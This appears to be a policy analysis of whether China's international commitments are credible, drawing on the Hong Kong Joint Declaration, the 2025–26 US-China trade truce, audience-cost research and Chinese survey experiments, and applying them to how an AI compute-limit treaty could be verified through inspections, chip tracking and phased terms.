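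China argues that the main legal purpose of the Sino-British Joint Declaration was the handover of Hong Kong, which is complete. It also points out that China's policies for Hong Kong appear in the text as its own declaration, and that it later put them into a domestic law, the Basic Law. Britain replies that the two governments agreed in paragraph 7 to implement the declarations and annexes, and that a promise to leave Hong Kong's system unchanged for 50 years could not expire after 20. The British reading follows the text more closely.

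The dispute became more serious in June 2020, when the NPC Standing Committee imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. China said the law was necessary to restore order after the protests of 2019. Britain called the law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration, and in March 2021 said China was in continuing non-compliance. The Joint Declaration gives no court the power to settle the matter, and China has never formally withdrawn from it. China has instead reinterpreted it, which let China keep the parts it wanted, including the transfer of Hong Kong, while rejecting Britain's right to complain about the rest.

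### The trade truce since 2025

The truce between China and the United States has lasted longer than seemed likely given their recent conflicts. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing responded with broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend many of these measures for a year. China also promised to buy American soybeans.

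The truce survived an early test in December 2025, when Washington approved about $11 billion of arms for Taiwan. China responded by imposing sanctions on American defence companies. It had cut off arms control talks over similar sales in 2024, so it evidently valued the truce more than those talks.

Unlike a treaty, the truce expires unless both governments keep renewing it. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an extension in September 2026 after meeting He Lifeng. China welcomed the extension as creating a stable environment for economic cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

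Beijing put the extension into effect on 9 November, the day before the truce would have expired. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) describes how several state bodies each extended their own measures until 10 January 2027:

- The State Council kept an additional tariff of 24 per cent suspended, while leaving a tariff of 10 per cent in place.
- The commerce ministry extended waivers for exports of certain critical minerals and kept its measures against 27 American companies suspended.
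- The transport ministry kept special port fees for ships linked to the United States suspended.

None of this needed a vote in the legislature. The State Council's tariff commission said it was carrying out the consensus Xi and Trump had reached in Washington. The United States also extended its own suspensions (Ma 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The White House was also still trying to bring rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China, for its part, objects to Washington's plan to replace some of Trump's tariffs, which American courts struck down,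 with new ones under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Beijing warned that it would adjust its countermeasures if that happened.

When Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that implementing what the two leaders had agreed was the key to keeping up momentum. They also decided to draw up an action plan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). But Ng (2026) reported continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as the main threats.

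The truce probably survives because each side can quickly hurt the other. China can withhold minerals, and the United States can raise tariffs or restrict chips. If either side became less vulnerable to the other's measures, it would have less reason to renew the truce.

### Does durability depend on the leader or the Party?

China may keep a commitment because the top leader still benefits from it, or because the Party as an institution preserves its commitments whoever leads it. If the leader matters most, commitments should be at greatest risk when the leader changes, but if the institution matters most, they should survive such changes and last roughly as long under any leader.

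| Commitment | Leader when China made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No first use, 1964 | Mao Zedong | Still official policy |
| Joint Declaration, 1984 | Deng Xiaoping | China reinterpreted it under Xi |
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1996 | Jiang Zemin | Still official policy, though the US alleges a breach |
| Pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Xi | Broken by 2018, according to the US |
| Arms control talks, 2023 | Xi | Xi's government suspended them after eight months |
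| Trade truce, 2025 | Xi | In force until 10 January 2027 |

Changes of leader have disrupted China's commitments less than one might expect. Zhao Ziyang signed the Joint Declaration as premier and fell from power in 1989, but China still adopted Hong Kong's Basic Law in 1990 and took over the territory on the agreed date. China also did not end its nuclear test moratorium or leave the WTO when Hu replaced Jiang in 2002 or when Xi replaced Hu in 2012. This supports the institutional explanation, though Deng, the real authority behind the Joint Declaration, kept great influence after 1989.

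The short-lived commitments are a problem for that explanation. Xi was in power when China made the hacking pledge and when China apparently broke it, and he opened and later closed the arms control talks. In these cases the benefits changed under the same leader. The older commitments may have lasted mainly because they continued to suit each new leader.

China can remove a senior minister without abandoning its commitments. The NPC Standing Committee dismissed Foreign Minister Qin Gang in July 2023 without giving a reason, and less than four months later Xi agreed with Biden to restore the military talks. The removal of Defence Minister Li Shangfu in October may even have helped, because he was under American sanctions, which China had cited when it refused a meeting in June. But Xi remained in charge throughout, so we can infer little from these cases about what would happen without him.

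The next Party congress, due in the autumn of 2027, may not settle the question either. Xi will be 74 and has no obvious successor. The Party has never set a term limit for its general secretary, and China removed the limit for its president in 2018. Even if Xi stays, the people below him will change. Wang Yi will also be 74, so someone else may soon manage the Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs office. Officials hoping for promotion may avoid risky initiatives until the new appointments are clear.

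CCTV said in August that the "constructive strategic stability" Xi and Trump agreed on in May 2026 would guide relations for three years or more. That period would extend past both the congress and the end of Trump's presidency. A new Chinese leader could easily keep the phrase while changing what it means.

On this evidence, the leader's interest explains whether China keeps complying better than institutional continuity does. Continuity better explains why the official wording survives, because the Party repeats established formulas from one document to the next and officials have little reason to risk removing one. Foreign governments should therefore expect many Chinese commitments to remain on paper after what they mean in practice has changed.

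### How the American record compares

The United States leaves agreements more often and more openly than China. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN's main climate treaty. China has remained in the Paris Agreement throughout.

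Formal exit is also easier for an American president than for the Chinese state. Presidents need the Senate's consent to ratify treaties but have repeatedly withdrawn from them without asking it. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. China's NPC Standing Committee would have to vote on a comparable withdrawal, even if the Party centre had already decided the outcome.

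A simple count of withdrawals would be unfair to the United States. China never joined the missile treaties or Open Skies, so it could not withdraw from them. American withdrawals are also public and often come with months of notice, while other countries may take years to detect that China has quietly failed to carry out its commitments. The Chinese legal scholar Jiang He argues in *条约退出机制* that withdrawals by powerful Western states can be lawful and still lack legitimacy. The same criticism could apply to a country that stays in a treaty but rejects its obligations.

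The two countries also tend to drop or suspend commitments at different times. Several of the American reversals came after a new president took office, and the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029. China has more often suspended commitments after disputes over Taiwan, and another dispute could interrupt an AI agreement at any time.

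## Whether other states can believe the Party's commitments

A government considering an AI agreement with China has to judge whether China will keep it. China's record of keeping and suspending commitments is of limited help, because few of those commitments resemble a limit on AI. Political scientists also assess a promise by what the leader would lose at home for breaking it. If the loss would be large, other states have a reason to believe the promise even when they distrust the leader.

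### Why the Chinese system invites doubt

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) uses the idea to model military crises in which two leaders confront each other in public and can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The penalty for backing down grows as the confrontation continues. A leader who is bluffing therefore has a reason to back down early, and each side can learn how serious the other is from how long it persists. In the model, the side whose domestic audience would penalize retreat more heavily is always less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage, and so to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

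The same reasoning applies to promises. If a prime minister expects to lose the next election for breaking a treaty, other states have a reason to rely on it. China's leaders face no contested election, and because they control the media, many citizens might never hear of a breach.

In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis argued that a policy is harder to reverse when more people or bodies ("veto players") have to agree to the change, and when they want different things. A body that always wants the same thing as another doesn't make reversal harder, whatever its formal powers. The NPC Standing Committee follows the Party centre, so the two count as a single veto player. The theory predicts that Chinese leaders could change course easily, but not that they would want to.

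Chinese courts apply some treaties in commercial cases, but no court could order the Politburo to honour one. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) explains how an active legislature makes a state's commitments easier to believe. Legislators who regularly take part in foreign policy raise their objections before the government commits itself, and the government later needs their votes for the laws and money that the agreement requires. A deal that survives this process probably has lasting support. But the argument depends on legislators being able to refuse. The NPC Standing Committee is not known to have rejected a treaty, so a foreign government can learn very little from its approval about how much support a treaty has.

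### Three replies

The political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged this view in 2008, as Li and Chen (2018) describe in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*. She argued that an autocrat can face audience costs too, if people at home can punish the leader and dislike backing down, and if foreigners can see this. In a one-party state those people are senior officials, not voters. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader in 1964, two years after he withdrew missiles from Cuba.

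Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999, assuming that a state is less likely to answer a threat with force if it believes the threat. The estimated chance of a forceful answer was about 27 per cent when either a democracy or a one-party state made the threat, and 48 per cent when a "personalist" ruler did. A personalist ruler was one who personally controlled the security services and senior appointments.

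China was a fairly clear case of one-party rule in 1999, but it has since moved towards personalist rule as Xi has concentrated power in himself. Officials who wanted to punish him for breaking a treaty would first have to find one another without his noticing. The argument that fear of punishment by other elites makes a leader keep his commitments is therefore weaker for China now than it was under Jiang or Hu.

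Robert Putnam's 1988 account of diplomacy as a "two-level game" supports a different defence of China's credibility. A negotiator has to satisfy both the foreign government and the people at home who must ratify the deal. Putnam distinguished leaders who choose to break an agreement from leaders who cannot get it approved. An American president can sign a treaty sincerely and then lose the vote in the Senate. Chinese leaders can nearly always get a treaty ratified, so concentrated power makes this kind of failure less likely, though it leaves them free to change their minds. Concentrated power also does not ensure that everyone complies, as the illegal production of CFC-11 showed.

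Chinese officials go further and present Party rule as a source of continuity. Wang Yi told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that China would be a factor of certainty in a changing world. China has no opposition party that could take office and cancel its predecessor's agreements. A party that expects to govern for decades also has a reason to keep its word, because it would suffer longer from a bad reputation. But the Party can completely change its policy while staying in power, as it did when it abandoned "zero-COVID".

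### What surveys of Chinese citizens found

Researchers have asked ordinary Chinese people how they would react to a broken promise, though they can't survey the few hundred officials who might remove a general secretary. Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 adults in 2014 and 2015 through an online panel, whose members were younger, better educated and more urban than the Chinese population.

In the first two waves of the experiment, 3,261 people read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. One group read that China stayed out, while the others read that China had threatened to push the invader out, or had gone further, and then backed down. Michael Tomz had already run the same experiment in the United States, so the results from the two countries can be compared.

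| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval in China (percentage points) | Rise in disapproval in the United States (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed its forces | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

Each rise is measured against the group told that their country had stayed out. The Chinese figure for a verbal threat comes from comparing two groups of about 630 people each, so its margin of error is roughly five points either way. Americans were more critical when their government had used more force before retreating, but Chinese respondents were not. Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese respondents gave their government some credit for showing its military strength.

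The third wave, in May 2015, came closer to testing a treaty promise. Its 2,114 respondents read about a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised to take part and sent nobody than when it stayed out from the start, and 10 points higher when it sent peacekeepers and withdrew them midway. But only a quarter of those who read about a broken promise disapproved. Among those who disapproved and gave a usable explanation, 62 per cent cited damage to China's reputation.

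Disapproval also doesn't necessarily lead people to punish the government. When Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they disliked a foreign policy, 40 per cent said there was nothing they could do, 17 per cent said they would complain on social media, and 2 per cent mentioned protest. Party members seemed less critical than other people in the military scenarios, where backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among members and 11 among non-members. That gap could be due to chance, because only 161 members read the version in which China stayed out.

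A government can also talk its way out of some of the damage. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a hypothetical conflict with Japan in a 2015 survey experiment. They found four ways for Chinese leaders to make retreat more acceptable:

- threatening economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's peaceful identity
- accepting UN mediation
- stressing the economic costs of war

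An American military threat had the opposite effect, because Quek and Johnston found that approval fell when the government yielded to one.

The wording of a commitment also affects whether other states can believe it. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) report two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that it never carried out. If people judge promises in the same way, a leader could break a vague pledge on AI with almost no public disapproval.

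Foreign experts take Chinese public opinion into account. For *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 specialists in international affairs, mostly in the Indo-Pacific. When a hypothetical crisis was kept private, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After learning about Chinese public opinion, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those elsewhere to raise their estimates of China's resolve.

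### From military threats to treaties

Participants in all these experiments were told plainly what their government had done. If a Chinese laboratory secretly trained a model larger than a treaty allowed, almost nobody in China would know. If the United States discovered the violation, Chinese censors could suppress the news or state media could call it slander. The peacekeeping result therefore probably overstates the public reaction to a secret breach.

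Nationalism may also encourage Chinese leaders to break an AI agreement. Backing down from a threat makes them look weak, but ignoring a limit on Chinese AI could make them look strong, especially if Washington had pressed for the limit. A leader who suspended AI inspections after an American arms sale to Taiwan, for example, might gain popularity. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Chinese leaders can show resolve by allowing anti-foreign protests, because protests are risky for them and hard to suppress. Such protests make it more believable that China will stand firm in a dispute, but not that it will keep a concession it has already made.

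Breaking an AI treaty would be more like breaking a promise of restraint than like failing to carry out a threat. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, designed an experiment with eight versions of a territorial dispute, in some of which the Chinese government pledges restraint and then escalates. They expected the public to disapprove of this as well as of failing to carry out a threat. They also tested whether the government could soften the reaction by saying that the other side had betrayed its trust. Beijing would very likely say something similar if it abandoned an AI agreement.

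The surveys are good evidence that many Chinese people think their country should keep its word. In the peacekeeping survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that a country's reputation is very important and that countries must honour their commitments. But the surveys give little reason to think public opinion would stop Xi from breaking an agreement if he thought it necessary. One respondent said that promises mean nothing to powerful countries, and gave the United States as an example.

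### How inspection can replace domestic constraint

A simple model shows how other states could rely on China even if its leader had nothing to fear at home. Suppose China has agreed to limit its AI training runs, and its leader is considering a larger one in secret. The numbers here are invented:

- Cheating brings a gain worth 10.
- Getting caught costs 20, through retaliation and the loss of the agreement.
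- Reversing the commitment costs the leader an amount *d* at home.

If *p* is the chance of detection, the leader's expected gain from cheating is 10 − *d* − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below (10 − *d*)/20.

| Cost at home (*d*) | Cheating pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 10 or more | It never pays |

Deterring a leader from cheating takes a 30 per cent chance of detection if he would lose 4 at home, and 50 per cent if he would lose nothing there. Inspectors can therefore make up for the missing domestic constraint by raising the chance of detection by 20 percentage points. Foreign governments can't measure how much Xi would lose at home (*d*), but they can negotiate over how many sites inspectors visit and how often. The cautious approach is to assume that *d* is zero and ask for enough inspection to deter cheating on its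 own.

No single inspection has to be very effective. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a violation, the chance that at least one finds it is 49 per cent after three inspections and 59 per cent after four. But the later inspections help only if they happen before China has got what it wanted from cheating. The inspections would also have to be independent, and they may not be if the same trick can fool every inspector.

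### Where the model misleads

The model assumes that the leader suffers the domestic penalty, *d*, even if foreigners never discover the cheating. That could be true if senior officials knew and disapproved, but the public would react only to a violation that became known. If the leader suffers *d* only when caught, cheating benefits the leader when the chance of detection is below 10/(20 + *d*). If *d* is 4, deterring cheating then requires a 42 per cent chance of detection instead of 30 per cent.

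Catching a violation also does not guarantee a response. Governments often hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for China's alleged nuclear test in 2020, or when ending an agreement would hurt them too. In the model, if the other side retaliated only half the time, the expected penalty for getting caught would fall from 20 to 10. A leader with no domestic constraint would then gain from cheating unless detection were certain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, covers detection but not the response.

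False alarms also weaken deterrence, because an honest government may suffer retaliation anyway. Deterrence depends on the difference between a cheat's chance of being accused and an honest party's. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest China 5 per cent of the time, they would need a 55 per cent chance of catching real cheating to deter it as strongly as before.

The gain from cheating is the least certain number. A leader who thought that one secret project could give China lasting military superiority might value it at far more than 20. Even certain detection would not deter the project then, although early detection would still give other countries time to react. The model also treats cheating as the leader's decision. A company or military laboratory might break the limit without Xi's knowledge, and inspectors would then help him as well as the other side.

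### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed agreements that would depend heavily on inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The two countries would sit on an executive council and could each collect their own evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times the computing power the ban would allow.

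The limit on unmonitored chips is so low because a larger number could quickly do enough training to break the ban. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so sixteen would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 5,000 would need about six days. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its claim that investigators can detect a hidden facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents. That analysis does not establish whether they could find a smaller one, and a facility half that size could break the ban within a week.

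For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced chips, but China makes some of its own, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip plants as well as data centres.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin at once. Inspectors would visit the data centres that a government had declared, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as ready to use, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strongest audits are not yet feasible. In these, inspectors would look for deception by visiting at short notice and testing hardware to destruction.

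Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. One solution is for each data centre to keep a log of its jobs. Inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs in another data centre that both governments trusted, and compare the results. If the logged jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few would remain for a banned training run. This is much harder than counting, because it needs shared computers that neither side can use to steal the other's secrets.

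Governments could first gain some experience with less intrusive methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using American export controls to test checks that a later AI agreement might need. In one, an auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre. In another, a chip replies to a signal from a trusted server. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

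Beijing may distrust methods that Washington developed to keep chips out of China. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, including location tracking, in a chip made for the Chinese market. Beijing would be more likely to accept a jointly designed system tested on both American and Chinese data centres.

### Terms that would make China's word more believable

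A promise is useful evidence of a government's intentions only if a government planning to break it would be less likely to make it. Suppose foreign officials think it equally likely that Chinese leaders mean to keep or to break a treaty. If sincere leaders would ratify it 95 per cent of the time and insincere ones 90 per cent, ratification should raise the officials' confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. If sincere leaders would accept intrusive inspections 60 per cent of the time and insincere ones 15 per cent, acceptance should raise it to 80 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a gesture that insincere leaders could easily make deserves little weight.

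**Ratification by the legislature** is useful mainly because formal withdrawal would then legally require another vote. It is weak evidence that the leadership will comply.

A published Party document would be stronger evidence of commitment, because it would direct the officials who have to carry out the agreement. Ideally, the Central Committee and the State Council would issue it jointly, and it would repeat the treaty's actual limits and make violations punishable under Party discipline. Officials could then quote it to a company or ministry that wanted an exemption. Publication would also make it harder for the leadership to tell Chinese citizens that the limits had never existed. The Party could still replace the document or contradict it in a secret instruction, so foreign governments should use it to supplement inspections, not replace them.

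**Naming the responsible bodies** would help most with accidents and unauthorised violations. An agreement should identify the Chinese office that answers questions about data centres and the official who can let inspectors in, and set a deadline for each. Negotiators can easily leave these details out, as they did with the AI incident channel. The armed forces would need their own named contact under the Central Military Commission.

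**Phasing in a treaty** would limit what either side could gain from a single betrayal. In the model, cheating on a treaty that takes effect all at once brings a gain of 10. If the treaty had five stages, each offering a gain of 2, and the loss from getting caught stayed at 20, a 10 per cent chance of detection at each stage would be enough to deter cheating. The two governments could start by exchanging lists of large data centres, then allow visits to a few of them, and accept limits on training only after the visits had worked. This protection fades towards the end, when each side has less future cooperation to lose. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

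**Inspection** would raise confidence the most, since it is the only one of these measures that could reveal secret cheating. It can't stop a country from openly abandoning its commitments, so the exit terms have to deal with that. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events.

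Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest construction of a frontier AI data centre took about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could leave in time to keep ahead of it. The notice period would also give the United States some warning if China decided to leave. Longer notice would give more warning, but a government that felt trapped might cheat instead. China's own procedures would probably not delay its exit. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

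China usually steps back from an agreement by suspending cooperation while remaining a party, which a clause on withdrawal would not cover. The treaty could let either side suspend its own limits if the other blocked inspections for more than 30 days. China could still cut off contact over Taiwan, but it could not keep benefiting from American restraint while it did so.

### Beijing's doubts about American promises

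Chinese leaders have similar reasons to doubt Washington, since American presidents have repeatedly left treaties without asking the Senate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) find that the United States would find it hard to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, especially if it were certain to be the only country to get the technology.

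One difficulty in the model is the "power shift" problem. The United States may have reason to keep a promise while China can retaliate, but lose that reason once AI has given the United States overwhelming strength. The gain from cheating would grow after the treaty was signed, while the penalty for getting caught would shrink. The other difficulty, the "type shift" problem, is that a country's intentions can change when new people take office or when power changes the people already there. Chinese officials could believe an American president's promises and still worry about what the next president would do.

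American elections might do little to make US promises to China more believable. Voters can punish a president who breaks a promise, but Patell and Guest doubt they would if the promise was to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. That weakens the claim that democracies have a natural advantage in making believable commitments.

Private companies further complicate the American promise. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. Beijing would therefore want any agreement to bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as tightly as it bound the Pentagon. Beijing would also notice that a freeze could preserve the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months.

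Public opinion in China and the United States may make compromise harder. Parallel survey experiments found signs of "security dilemma" thinking in both countries, according to *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong page that summarises the research. A security dilemma arises when each side's attempts to protect itself look threatening to the other. Asking people to take the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and could backfire when people felt their identity or goals were threatened.

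The United States can offer an assurance that China can't easily match, because Congress could write the treaty's limits into a statute that bound companies and future presidents. Repealing it would normally require both houses and the president to agree, so when different parties control them, either party could block it. American newspapers, courts and whistleblowers would also make violations harder to hide, so Beijing would start with a better chance of detecting American cheating than Washington would have of detecting Chinese cheating.

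This openness creates a bargaining problem, because equal inspections would reveal more new information about China than about the United States. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as easier access to chips or closer inspection of the leading American laboratories. Washington would be reluctant to grant either, but it could not expect Chinese leaders to accept inspectors in their data centres if it refused to allow inspectors in its own.
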